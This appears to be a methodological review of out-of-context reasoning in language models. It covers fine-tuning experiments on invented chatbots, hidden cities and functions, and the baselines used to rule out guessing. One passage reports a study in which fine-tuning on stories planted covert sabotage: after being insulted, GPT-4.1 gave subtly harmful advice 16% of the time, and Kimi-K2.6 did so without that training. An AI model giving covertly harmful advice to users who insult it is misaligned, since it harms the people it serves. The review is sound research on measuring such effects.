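# Separating genuine out-of-context inference from priors and surface shortcuts in language models

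## What is out-of-context inference, and what could imitate it?

Out-of-context reasoning is a language model's ability to reach a conclusion that depends on its training data when neither the evidence nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the output. Researchers usually study it by fine-tuning a trained model on new material, then asking questions that the material doesn't answer outright. A correct answer may come from inference, but it may also come from a habit learned in earlier training or a clue in the question, and much of the experimental design is meant to distinguish these explanations.

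A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Pretraining runs the model through an enormous collection of web pages, papers and code, and supplies most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. After that, the weights stay fixed while the model produces outputs from users' prompts. Information can therefore reach an answer through the prompt or through the weights, and only the prompt can be read directly.

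Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrates the difference by asking who won the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts, her birth year (1989) and that year's winner, without writing out the steps. If the model first writes the year and then the winner, the reasoning is in context and a reader can check it. Evans places the unwritten steps in this example in the forward pass, the single run of computation that produces the next piece of text. In other cases, the work may happen gradually during training, as the model learns a compact way to store many scattered observations.

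Some definitions in the literature are much looser than others. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes out-of-context reasoning as recalling specific training facts that the context does not contain, which would cover naming the capital of France. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) required the prompt and the training document to have a non-obvious relation that takes real understanding of both to see. They also conceded that nearly everything a language model does relies to some degree on information outside the prompt. The inference makes the topic interesting, but it is hard to establish.

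Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of experiment:

- Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one named Pangolin that answers in German, and tested whether the models would then answer as Pangolin.
- Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned models on distances between known cities and a mysterious "City 50337", then asked which city it was.
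- Betley and colleagues, whose work Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set out to extend, fine-tuned models on risky choices and asked them to describe their attitude to risk.

### The latent fact and the missing comparison

*Connecting the Dots* supplies a general form for such experiments. There is a latent fact, *z*. One process, φ_T, uses *z* to generate the training documents. A different process, φ_E, uses the same *z* to generate the test questions:

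D = {d₁, …, dₙ} ~ φ_T(z)  Q ~ φ_E(z)

The model trains on D, then answers a question from Q with nothing from D in the prompt. In the hidden-city experiment, *z* is the identity of City 50337, which is Paris. φ_T yields statements such as the city's distance from Sydney, and φ_E yields questions such as which country it is in or what people eat there. Apart from the code number, the statements and questions look nothing alike. A model should be able to do well on Q only by working out *z* and combining it with what it learned about France in pretraining.

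In this design, no single document is enough to determine *z*. One distance is consistent with a ring of places on the globe. In another task, the latent fact is a coin's bias, and each document reports individual flips. It takes at least 122 observations to distinguish, at 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time.

The chatbot experiment fits the framework less neatly. Its documents state explicitly that Pangolin answers in German but give no examples, so the model has to produce the behaviour from a description alone. In the risk experiment, by contrast, the training data contains many examples of the behaviour but no description of it.

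The weak point in all this is the word "only". A researcher can intend that the questions be answerable only through *z*, and be wrong. Berglund and colleagues put the necessary assumption in a footnote: to credit an answer to a training document, one must assume that the model would not have guessed it without training on that document or another with the same information. This is a counterfactual condition, and it can be written as a difference:

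effect = P(correct answer | trained on D) − P(correct answer | trained on D without the evidence for z)

The phrase about other documents with the same information is important because the comparison has to remove all the evidence for *z*. In their main experiments, Berglund and colleagues included 300 rewordings of each chatbot description. Deleting only one would presumably change almost nothing, and someone who ran that comparison might conclude that the descriptions had no influence.

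The first term of the difference is an experiment's reported accuracy, and the second is harder to measure. The direct way is to train a matched control model on the same data without the relevant documents, as Berglund and colleagues did in one experiment by removing every description of Pangolin. This requires another training run for each fact under test, so researchers often use a substitute that needs no extra training, such as the model before fine-tuning or the fine-tuned model's answers to the same question about a different item.

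### Cheaper explanations

Six rival explanations recur.

- The answer may come from a prior, a tendency that earlier training left behind. Asked how much it values high ceilings when choosing a flat, a model can say "a lot" because most people do. Plunkett and colleagues guarded against this by drawing the preferences at random, so that their models were just as likely to have learned a preference for low ceilings.
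- A common guess is sometimes right. *Connecting the Dots* gives the case of a model that, asked to define an unknown function, will offer x + 14 some of the time whatever the fine-tuning data contained. If x + 14 is one of the functions in the experiment, that guess earns credit.
- The test prompt may contain a hint. One question that Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, put to their models was whether they write secure or insecure code. The wording tells the model which trait is at issue and offers two answers to pick from.
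- Word association can stand in for understanding. If "Pangolin" and "German" keep turning up together in training, the name alone may pull the output towards German.
- The model may be repeating a memorised answer. Evans admits that researchers often cannot be sure about this, and that they look for questions whose answers seem very unlikely to exist ready-made in the training text.
- For questions about the model itself, generic knowledge of AI assistants may be enough. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well, and calls such testimony "a generic prior in first-person clothing".

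The counterfactual condition controls well for some of these and poorly for others. A control model that was not trained on the evidence for *z* still has its pretraining, the hint in the question and general information about AI assistants. If one of those produced the answer, the control model will produce it too, and the difference between the two models will disappear.

Word association and memorisation can both pass a comparison with a control model that never saw the fine-tuning documents, because both depend on those documents. A model that has merely linked "Pangolin" with German will beat the control by a large and real margin without any inference. To detect this, researchers must keep the training data the same and change the question, so that it shares no telling words with the documents and takes a form the model was not trained on. Berglund and colleagues give the example of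 a German reply that a model could produce in three ways that can't be told apart from the output alone. The model could obey an instruction in the prompt, reproduce a training example that matches the prompt exactly, or, if the prompt mentions only a company, combine a document linking that company to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German.

If fine-tuning teaches a model which functions are in use but not which name goes with which function, the model will still beat the original on a test of definitions by guessing among those functions. Comparing the two models can't reveal this guessing. A better control is to ask about the wrong name and count how often the target answer still appears.

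### Never learned, or learned simply

All six rival explanations imply that the model never inferred *z* from the evidence. A different objection is that the model did learn *z*, but by a mechanism too simple to count as reasoning. People confuse the two objections, which causes problems because evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

The second objection draws mainly on *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* by Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned an open model with LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original ones untouched. In many cases the adapter did little more than add a steering vector, a fixed direction in the model's internal activations that pushes its output towards some concept. They tentatively suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them for many purposes.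 Training would then strengthen the direction for risk, changing both the model's choices and its answer to a question about its attitude to risk.

This account suggests that the model did not review its own decisions and draw a conclusion from them, but it does not support the claim that the model was guessing. The training data determined the vector's direction, and a model trained on cautious choices acquired a vector associated with words for caution. The result therefore still meets the counterfactual condition.

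Researchers who accept the steering result disagree about what it means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a sign that models' awareness of their tendencies comes partly from an introspective mechanism. Bozoukov and colleagues, who got similar results with insecure code and a word-guessing game, suggest that the models may instead be adopting "self-aware personas" specific to each context. Both interpretations assume that fine-tuning produced the tendency.

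*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that fine-tuning in Plunkett and colleagues' random-preference experiment might have updated the model's stored knowledge about its own preferences. If so, the model reports its preferences accurately by retrieving a fact about itself, without monitoring its decision process. This objection is a serious problem for a claim about introspection but nearly harmless to a claim about out-of-context inference, since the numerical preferences appeared nowhere in the training data and the model had to infer them from examples of choices.

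The two objections also call for different tests. Researchers can use baselines, control models and reworded questions to test whether the model learned *z*. To find out how it learned *z*, they mostly have to examine the model's internals, which requires access to its weights.

### What closed fine-tuning services hide

Many of the best-known experiments used closed models from OpenAI, whose weights researchers cannot inspect. *Connecting the Dots* relied mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Plunkett and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researcher uploads a file of examples, OpenAI trains the model on it, and the researcher can then prompt the trained model.

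Researchers had good reasons to work this way. The effects tend to be stronger in larger models. Berglund and colleagues saw accuracy rise with size, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where *Connecting the Dots* compared them. Training a large model oneself takes expensive hardware. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025), a study of automatic grading, reports that a single 48-gigabyte graphics card can handle a model of at most 8 billion parameters (weights), even with a memory-saving method.

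The same study notes that OpenAI does not publish parameter counts or key details of the architecture, and does not let customers download their fine-tuned models. Nobody outside the company can therefore search such a model for a steering vector. Researchers also cannot check whether the pretraining data already contained an answer. They can avoid much of this difficulty by inventing the test material, because no pretraining document could have revealed what a freshly generated code number stands for. *Connecting the Dots* similarly argues that its basic method needs no assumptions about the pretraining data. This argument is convincing for hidden cities but less so for questions about a model's own character, because pretraining text contains a great deal about AI systems.

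Even the training method is uncertain. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, state that OpenAI's service adjusts all of a model's parameters. In a paper from the same month, *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) assume that it uses LoRA and say that the documentation does not explain the method in any detail. The method can determine whether the effect appears at all. When Wang and colleagues put adapters on every layer of their open model, it showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on the function and hidden-city tasks. With an adapter on one well-chosen layer, it did well on the functions and had some success on the cities.

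Several of these experiments already cannot be repeated exactly, because closed models are also withdrawn over time. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, fine-tuned versions of the original GPT-3 models, the family that Berglund and colleagues used, stopped being accessible in January 2024. The page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

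Newer work has moved towards models with downloadable weights. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3, and Bozoukov and colleagues used models from the Gemma and Qwen families. *Connecting the Dots* had already repeated one of its five tasks on the open model Llama 3, with similar results. Researchers can now also fine-tune such models through hosted services. One of these, Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives them control over the training algorithm and the data. With the weights, a researcher can see what fine-tuning changed but not what was in the pretraining data, so experiments on open models need the same baselines.

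## Could the model have guessed the answer without learning it?

The five hidden cities in *Connecting the Dots* were all famous: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. A model that had learned nothing about City 50337 might still guess "Paris". The stock guess of x + 14 poses the same problem for functions. When the correct answer is also a common guess, it is weak evidence of learning unless the researcher knows how often the model would give it without having learned it.

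The researchers deliberately chose famous cities because a strong prior can override the evidence in the training data. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even though it had been trained on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Using famous cities avoids this problem, but only because the prior then favors the right answer, which makes the baselines more important.

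### What a guesser would score

Scoring higher than the model before fine-tuning does not show that a model has learned where City 50337 is. The original model has the same pretraining and can be asked the same question, but it has seen no data about City 50337. It usually refuses to say what the number stands for, so it scores near zero. A model that learned from fine-tuning only to stop refusing and name a famous city would easily beat it.

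Multiple-choice questions mostly solve this, because the untrained model will usually pick a letter. For the hidden cities, *Connecting the Dots* uses the untrained model as a baseline only on multiple-choice questions. Even then, the baseline can be too low. In one test, the researchers asked how many functions the training data had involved and forced the untrained models to choose one of five options. GPT-3.5 gave the right option roughly 20% probability, which is chance, but GPT-4 gave it substantially less, so a fine-tuned GPT-4 could have beaten its baseline by choosing letters at random.

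For questions with free-form answers, the researchers usually used a shuffled-prompt baseline, in which they asked the same fine-tuned model about the wrong names. For the function x + 14, for example, they counted how often the model answered "x + 14" when asked to define the other functions. The model's tendency to answer and its favourite guesses are the same whether the name is right or wrong.

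The arithmetic is easiest to see with the experiment's 19 functions, each of which had its own random name. Let *a* be the average probability of the right definition under the right name, and *v* the share of all answers that are one of the 19 definitions. The remaining *v* − *a* is spread over the 18 wrong definitions, so averaged over all the functions:

score = a  baseline = (v − a) / 18

If every answer is one of the 19 definitions, *v* is 1. A model with no idea which name goes with which function has *a* = 1/19, and its baseline is (18/19)/18, which is also 1/19, or 5.3%. (If the right name stays in the shuffle, the baseline is *v*/19, which is exactly 1/19 for any model that sticks to the list.) Some invented cases show how the two numbers move:

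| What the model does | Score under the right name | Score under other names |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers x + 14 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Picks one of the 19 at random | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Gives an irrelevant answer half the time, otherwise picks at random | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Gives an irrelevant answer half the time, and the right one 4% of the time | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Is right 40% of the time, and otherwise gives another of the 19 | 40.0% | 3.3% |

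A model that always answers x + 14 gets a perfect score on the function that adds 14, but it gives the same answer for every other function name, so it does no better than the baseline.

Irrelevant answers make the baseline easier to beat. The model that is right 4.0% of the time beats its 2.6% baseline, although random picks from the list would be right more often. With enough samples, that difference would still be evidence of some link between names and functions, but hardly evidence that the model knows the functions. Irrelevant answers do occur in practice, as when some names beginning with "py" led the fine-tuned models to print something like Python's internal label for a function instead of a definition.

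A similar problem affected a task in which the model had to learn whether hidden variables were 0 or 1. The fine-tuned models often gave answers of the wrong type, such as a number where the question called for "True" or "False". A model could therefore score below the 50% expected from random guessing and still score above the shuffled-prompt baseline. For their overall comparisons, the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the valid answers summed to 100%, which put the baseline back at 50%.

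The shuffled-prompt baseline controls for guesses that ignore the name, but it can't show how the model linked the name to the answer. The name itself might suggest the answer, or a training document might state it outright. The model might also have learned only part of the latent fact and filled in the rest from its prior. This last possibility is a real concern for the hidden cities because they lie on five different continents. A model that had inferred only that City 50337 was in Europe, and then named a famous European city, would often say "Paris". It would rarely say "Paris" for the numbers assigned to Tokyo or Lagos, so it would easily beat the baseline.

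When some answers are correct more often than others, a model's accuracy should also be compared with the most-common-answer baseline, which is the score it would get by always giving the most common answer. If 80% of a function's outputs are even, a model that always says "even" will be right 80% of the time. Of the 19 functions in *Connecting the Dots*, 15 return whole numbers, two return decimals and two return True or False, so a model that always answered "whole number" when asked for a function's output type would have scored 79%. *Connecting the Dots* avoids this by drawing the three types equally often, which lowers that score to 33%.

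The baseline for predicting the outputs themselves was a random-target baseline, which compares the model's answers with the correct answers for other, randomly chosen inputs, rather than a most-common-answer baseline. For x mod 2, which is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, both baselines give about 50%. They differ when one answer is much more common than the others. The function max(n, −2) returns −2 for 98 of the 198 possible inputs, so a model that always says "−2" is right about half the time. The random-target baseline for a perfectly accurate model would be only about a quarter, which is too low in a case like this.

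### The hidden cities

In its hidden-city task, Locations, *Connecting the Dots* labels each place with a random five-digit number so that the model can't use pretraining knowledge to identify the city from its label. In both training and testing, the model was told in the same standing instructions that a GPS company uses such numbers for cities around the world. The model can therefore tell that City 50337 stands for a city, but the instructions don't distinguish it from the other four places.

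The training documents gave distances and compass directions between each hidden place and 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away. Without that limit, a document might have put City 50337 a few kilometres from Versailles, and the model could have learned the answer by association with the neighbouring town. The researchers chose each known city by drawing a country at random and taking its largest unused city, so that countries with many cities wouldn't dominate the data and bias the model.

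They added a random error of up to 200 km in either direction to every distance, converted about half the distances to miles, and rounded to the nearest hundred, to stop the model from matching a distance to an exact figure it remembered from pretraining. Over 500 known cities, the errors would average out to an uncertainty of roughly 10 km, and Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart. The training data therefore contained enough information to tell the two cities apart, and the model's mistake came from the way it used the data.

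The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times on 25,225 documents, showing it each document once. Each run used new code numbers, wordings and document order, so the result could not have come from one lucky code number. However, all ten runs used the same five cities, so they provide little evidence about how the method would work on less famous places.

When the researchers asked for distances to known cities that had not appeared in training, the models were typically off by 283 km for cities at least 2,000 km away. They did worse on closer cities, probably because they had never had to output such short distances. An error of 283 km could leave several cities as plausible answers, and a model that chose the most famous of them would get Paris right and Ankara wrong. This fits the researchers' report that the model can tell London from Paris but has trouble telling Paris from a small city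 in France.

The models named the right city 56% of the time on average when asked to answer in their own words, excluding refusals. Popularity alone can't explain that figure. For any one question, the probabilities of the five city names add up to at most 100%, so the shuffled-prompt baseline, averaged over the five cities, can't exceed 20%. The models must have learned something that distinguished one number from another.

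The multiple-choice questions tested how much the models had learned. If the options had been Paris, Tokyo and three other cities on different continents, knowing the continent would have been enough. The researchers therefore also listed Paris with Amsterdam, Berlin, London and Luxembourg, and in another version with Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice. The models could identify the right city in both versions. The French list is a weaker test than it looks because Paris is by far the best known of the five, so it is essential to compare the results with the untrained model's.

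The country questions contained a less obvious clue. When the options were France and the countries closest to it, even the untrained model did well, because it tended to choose the country surrounded by the others. The researchers fixed this by building the list around a different country. For Paris, they used the countries closest to Belgium, so that France was just one of the neighbours.

The researchers also asked which food was common in each hidden city. GPT-4 listed 20 foods for each country, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-3.5 could match to the right country, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance of the food. For Paris, the options might be boeuf bourguignon, beef Wellington and dishes from Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The fine-tuned models gave the right food 57% probability on average, compared with 20% for a random choice among five. The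 training documents never mentioned food, so the models could not find the answer by repeating them. But a model could answer correctly by knowing only the country, so the result doesn't show that it had identified the city.

The untrained model is not a perfect baseline for these questions, because Paris was the only hidden city among the options (Amsterdam, Berlin, London, Luxembourg and Paris). If fine-tuning had made all five hidden cities more prominent in the model without linking them to their numbers, the fine-tuned model could have chosen Paris for that reason, an advantage the untrained model would not have had. Another version of the question guards against this by using the five hidden cities as the options. The free-form result does too, since its baseline comes from the fine-tuned model.

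The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 five times. It did much better than GPT-3.5 on questions about the cities, and its typical distance error fell to about 180 km.

### Constants that are hard to guess

Simple functions such as x − 1 and 3x are common in pretraining text, so a model might need very little evidence to settle on one. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) provides evidence that models have priors over functions. When the prompt contained a few points from an unknown function, the models' predictions for the other points could default to a straight line or a steady rise or fall, even when the models failed to describe the pattern correctly in words.

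To reduce the help from familiar functions, *Connecting the Dots* fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a separate set of 20 functions, each of which added or subtracted a constant drawn at random from the range ±1,000. The models could write definitions even for functions such as x + 883. Someone guessing whole numbers in that range would hit 883 about once in 2,000 tries.

The new set also made it harder to memorise a table of answers. In the original experiment, inputs ran from −99 to 98, and the model saw each input and its output about 13 times. For the large constants, inputs ran from −1,999 to 1,998. With the same number of documents, each pair would appear about 0.6 times on average, so a memorised table would be missing many of the answers.

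The result for x + 883 calls for some caution because the function was one of 14 in the set for which the training data also included more complicated examples, such as applying one function to another's output. These examples did not state the constant, but they gave the model extra practice in using it. The six functions that the model saw only as plain inputs and outputs, including x + 338 and x − 851, provide a stricter test.

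The other reason is that every function in the set has the same form. Once a model assumes that a function adds a constant, it needs only one example to find the constant. If an input of 100 gives 983, the constant must be 883. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against guessing, but weak evidence that the model combined information from many documents. The experiment with hidden cities is better evidence of that, because a model can't identify a city from one distance.

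A failure in the original set also counts against guessing. The models showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, though they defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time. If the correct answers came from guessing popular functions, x + 5 should have been one of the easier ones. Instead, the models often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. They seem to have learned that the function added a small number, but could not specify which. The researchers could not explain why the models did better on x − 1, and they warn that results for individual functions are noisy.

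### The same documents in the prompt

The researchers also put the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. They placed 10, 100 or 200 relevant documents before each question and did not let the model write out its reasoning. On average, the prompted model did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks. It beat its baselines on both function tasks, the one with code names and the one without, but essentially failed to beat them on the hidden cities, the coins and the hidden 0-or-1 variables.

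*Connecting the Dots* concludes from this that simple pattern matching is unlikely to solve the tasks, and that the fine-tuned models probably did not work out the latent fact during the test by recalling memorised training documents. If GPT-3.5 can't identify Paris from 200 distances in its prompt, it presumably can't do so by recalling some of those distances from its weights. The models therefore probably learned the latent fact during fine-tuning.

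This is a reasonable argument for GPT-3.5 and the hidden cities, but it has several weak points. Fine-tuning used 5,045 documents per city, while the prompt held at most 200. The researchers argue that this shortage was probably not to blame, because going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference, but we can't tell from that what would happen with 5,000. On the 0-or-1 variables, GPT-3.5 could not do the training task with 200 examples in the prompt. It may have been bad at using prompts of this kind, in which case its failure is weak evidence about what it could do with information stored in its weights. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the tasks to demonstrate learning from fine-tuning and made no special effort to improve the prompts.

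The argument is weakest for the functions, where prompting worked. On some questions, such as those about composing functions, it worked better than fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 could evidently infer something about a function from examples in a single forward pass. Each pair appeared about 13 times in the original function experiment, and the comparison with prompting doesn't rule out that the fine-tuned model memorised some pairs and inferred the rule from them when asked.

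Applying the argument to newer models would be riskier still. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 used the documents in the prompt better than GPT-3.5 did on every task. GPT-4o also improved on GPT-3.5 at the hidden cities, though it did worse than the fine-tuned models. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, newer models can join two or three facts without writing out the steps. Their accuracy on questions that join two facts rises smoothly when the prompt repeats the problem or includes filler text, such as counting to 300. The more a model can do without writing anything down, the more plausible it is that the model recalls training examples and draws the conclusion during the test.

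Whether the inference happens in training or at test time matters much less for deciding whether the model guessed, because the answer depends on the training data either way. A more useful result is the prompted model's failure on the cities. The prompted model had the same pretraining as the fine-tuned models and answered the same questions, with relevant distances in its prompt, yet it did no better than its baseline. The fame of the cities and the wording of the questions were therefore not enough to produce the right answers.

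### Later experiments

Wang and colleagues came closest to replicating the experiment on a newer model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but they covered only part of it. Their hidden-city results concern Tokyo, and the single-layer adapters that had some success with it were on the middle layers, around layers 14 to 16. Adapters on all the layers at once failed, even though the city was just as famous and the questions were the same. This accidental control suggests that Tokyo's popularity did not produce the successes. It isn't a clean control, because training all the layers may have overfitted the model to the distance task and damaged its ability to answer other questions. A shuffled-prompt baseline with several hidden cities would be more convincing.

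Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, removed the prior. He trained small models from scratch on seven geometric tasks, such as calculating distances and angles, using 5,075 real cities that appeared only as code numbers. He then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the models on one task at a time, mixing in some of the original data and a few examples of the other tasks. The models could not have guessed where the invented cities were, because nothing in their earlier training data included them.

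When Park fine-tuned on distances, the models could use the invented cities in distance questions but not in the other six tasks. Fine-tuning on angles improved performance across all the tasks. Fine-tuning on distances together with another task often gave worse results than the better of the two alone. When he included the invented cities from the start of training, the model represented their positions as well as those of any other city, so their location in the middle of an ocean did not cause the poor results.

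This result is compatible with the Locations experiment. Park's models were small and had no knowledge of language, and he says it is unclear whether his findings extend to large models in natural settings. The GPT models also trained on compass directions, not just distances. But the contrast suggests a limit. GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris, so fine-tuning only had to connect a new number to it. Park's models had to learn each new city's location from scratch, and distances alone were not enough for that.

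## Do names or words in the test prompt give the answer away?

A code number such as City 50337 means almost nothing to a model before fine-tuning, but an ordinary word already has associations. Berglund and colleagues named their seven invented chatbots after animals. For example, Pangolin speaks German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross gets every answer wrong. The usual test prompt reported a user's question to Pangolin, such as "What's the weather like?", and ended with "Pangolin:", leaving the model to supply the reply.

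The prompt never mentions German, and no training document shows Pangolin replying to anybody, so a German reply can't come from following an instruction or repeating an example. The model must either infer from the description that Pangolin replies in German or simply associate the words "Pangolin" and "German".

### Plain descriptions, rewordings and aliases

The first version of the experiment failed. The researchers trained the largest GPT-3 model on one sentence per chatbot, repeated 300 times, and it averaged at most 6% across the seven tasks. The untrained model scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to errors in the automatic grading.

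Replacing the copies with 300 rewordings written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17%. Adding worked examples for three other chatbots, one of which answers in French, raised it to about 37%. Worked examples without the rewordings did not raise accuracy above the untrained baseline.

These averages hide large differences between the tasks. With both rewordings and worked examples, the scores were:

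| Chatbot | Task | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | LLaMA (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 9% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 1% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 51% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% | 2% |
| Narwhal | Label a text's sentiment | 10% | 15% |
| Quokka | Say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 76% |

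Quokka's task needs hardly any inference, because the description includes the sentence the model must produce. Even the smallest GPT-3 model succeeded 60% of the time. A model with a perfect score on this task and zero on the others would average 14%, so the 17% result could come almost entirely from Quokka. This is unconfirmed, because the per-chatbot scores come from the version with worked examples.

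Raccoon and Aardvark provide better evidence. No description of Aardvark contains the calling code for Zimbabwe, so the model has to combine the description with something it learned in pretraining. Word association might still explain much of the result. If the name "Aardvark" makes calling codes a more likely topic and the prompt then names a country, the model needs little else to produce that country's code.

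Pangolin's score is a reason not to overrate word association. ChatGPT had to include certain words, such as "German", when it reworded the descriptions, and the researchers discarded any rewording that lacked them. GPT-3 therefore had hundreds of chances to link "Pangolin" with "German", but it still replied in English. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked about them, but acting on a description was much harder.

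Berglund and colleagues added documents that gave each chatbot two aliases, so that the prompt could leave out the shared name. One set linked Pangolin to a fictitious company, Latent, and to a "64k-context window", without mentioning German. The test prompt referred only to "the AI assistant with a 64k context window", which shares no keyword with the description of the task. A model had to connect the alias to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored highest, at 9%.

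The researchers argue that the models were nevertheless reasoning out of context. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the test questions in German, and they say only out-of-context reasoning could explain this.

This is a good argument against lucky guessing, since a model seldom answers an English question in German for no reason. It is a much weaker argument against a general tendency to answer in German. With that same wording, the models scored zero on the other six tasks, which would also happen if they answered in German whatever the alias. The training data could have encouraged this tendency, because it included worked examples of a chatbot replying in French. To rule it out, we would need to know how often the models replied in German to the other chatbots' aliases.

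The argument also concerns different models and a different wording from those behind the 9% score. It is odd that GPT-3 could answer in German from an alias but scored 0% with Pangolin's own name in the prompt. However, the two results used different wordings, so they aren't directly comparable. On its own, the alias experiment is weak evidence of inference.

### Removing only the Pangolin documents

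Berglund and colleagues' strongest result comes from a matched control model. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on descriptions of ten chatbots, and a control copy on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin, one of the ten. The two datasets differed by less than 10%.

Both models then went through reinforcement learning, which samples replies from a model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The prompts asked, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The score for a reply *y* was:

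R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × is_german(y)

Sentiment was scored from 0 to 1, and the second term added 10 points if the reply was in German. A model could do reasonably well by writing cheerful reviews but about ten times better by writing in German, though the prompt contained no hint of this.

The control model learned to write more positive reviews, but it never found the larger reward and levelled off at about 0.95. The model fine-tuned on text about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. These figures are averages over 50 runs per condition, from five rounds of fine-tuning with ten rounds of reinforcement learning each.

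A comparison with an untrained model would have been much less convincing, because fine-tuning changes many things at once. The treated model was also fine-tuned on examples of one chatbot replying in French and on text saying that another speaks Spanish. Either could have made foreign-language replies common enough for the reward to reinforce German ones. The control model was trained on the same French and Spanish material, and its prompts contained the same name, so it could also have used any link between "Pangolin" and German from pretraining. The only systematic difference between the two models was the descriptions of Pangolin.

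Reinforcement learning also magnifies small differences, so the reward can turn occasional German replies into a habit. The experiment therefore shows that the descriptions made German replies less rare, but not that the model would have behaved like Pangolin without the reward. The control model also wasn't trained on the relevant documents, and no control of that kind can separate inference from word association. A stricter control would be trained on 300 sentences saying that Pangolin refuses to speak German, which would keep "Pangolin" and "German" together but change the meaning.

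*Story Imprinting* (2026) applies a similar control to a newer model, GPT-4.1. The researchers fine-tuned it on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In some of the stories, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The datasets differed only in how many such stories they contained. When a user insulted the model during an ordinary conversation, it gave harmful advice this often:

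- 0.3% of the time without any fine-tuning;
- 0.9% after training on 6,000 harmless stories;
- 16% when 100 of the 6,000 stories showed the sabotage.

When the user stayed polite, the model trained on those 100 stories never gave harmful advice. The characters' names varied from story to story, so no single name could trigger the behaviour in the test. None of the 12 test scenarios appeared among the 140 used for the stories.

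The untrained model and the matched control gave nearly the same result here, partly by luck. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, gave harmful advice after an insult at a rate well above zero even without any sabotage stories. The researchers read some of the conversations and found that the model abandoned its earlier safe advice, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection. Without the two baselines, they could easily have attributed all of the harmful advice to the stories.

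### What a name brings with it

During pretraining, a model learns which words tend to appear near each other. Quokkas are small marsupials famous for seeming to smile, so the name "Quokka" may make friendly and harmless talk a little more likely. Naming a German-speaking chatbot "Dachshund" would be worse, because the model might be more likely to respond in German even before training on any descriptions of the chatbot, and researchers could mistake that for something it learned from them.

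The shuffled-prompt baseline misses this problem, but researchers can deal with it by swapping the behaviours between names and training again.

As an invented example with the seven chatbots, suppose that a description adds 10 percentage points to the model's score on any task. Suppose also that the name "Quokka" by itself makes the sentence about being helpful and harmless 35 points more likely, and that no other name has an effect. With the original pairing, the average score is 10 + 35/7 = 15%. Wrong names never produce right answers, so the shuffled-prompt baseline is zero, and all 15 points look like learning even though 5 of them come from the name.

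Now move every task up one place in the list. Pangolin answers incorrectly, Albatross gives opposites, and so on down to Quokka, which takes over German. Train a new model on the new descriptions, and keep going until every name has had every task, which takes seven runs. The pull of "Quokka" now helps in only one of 49 pairings, so the average score falls to 10 + 35/49 = 10.7%. In the other six runs, the same pull raises the score for a wrong name, which brings the baseline up to 35/49 = 0.7%. The difference is 10 points, exactly what the descriptions contributed. (Real effects might not add up so neatly.)

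Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, ran a version of this test with cities and languages. They fine-tuned five open models on invented people, giving everyone's city but only a fifth of the people's languages. The models then had to work out the remaining languages. The researchers paired each city with its real language in one version, so people in Paris spoke French, and with a wrong language in another, so people in Paris might speak Japanese.

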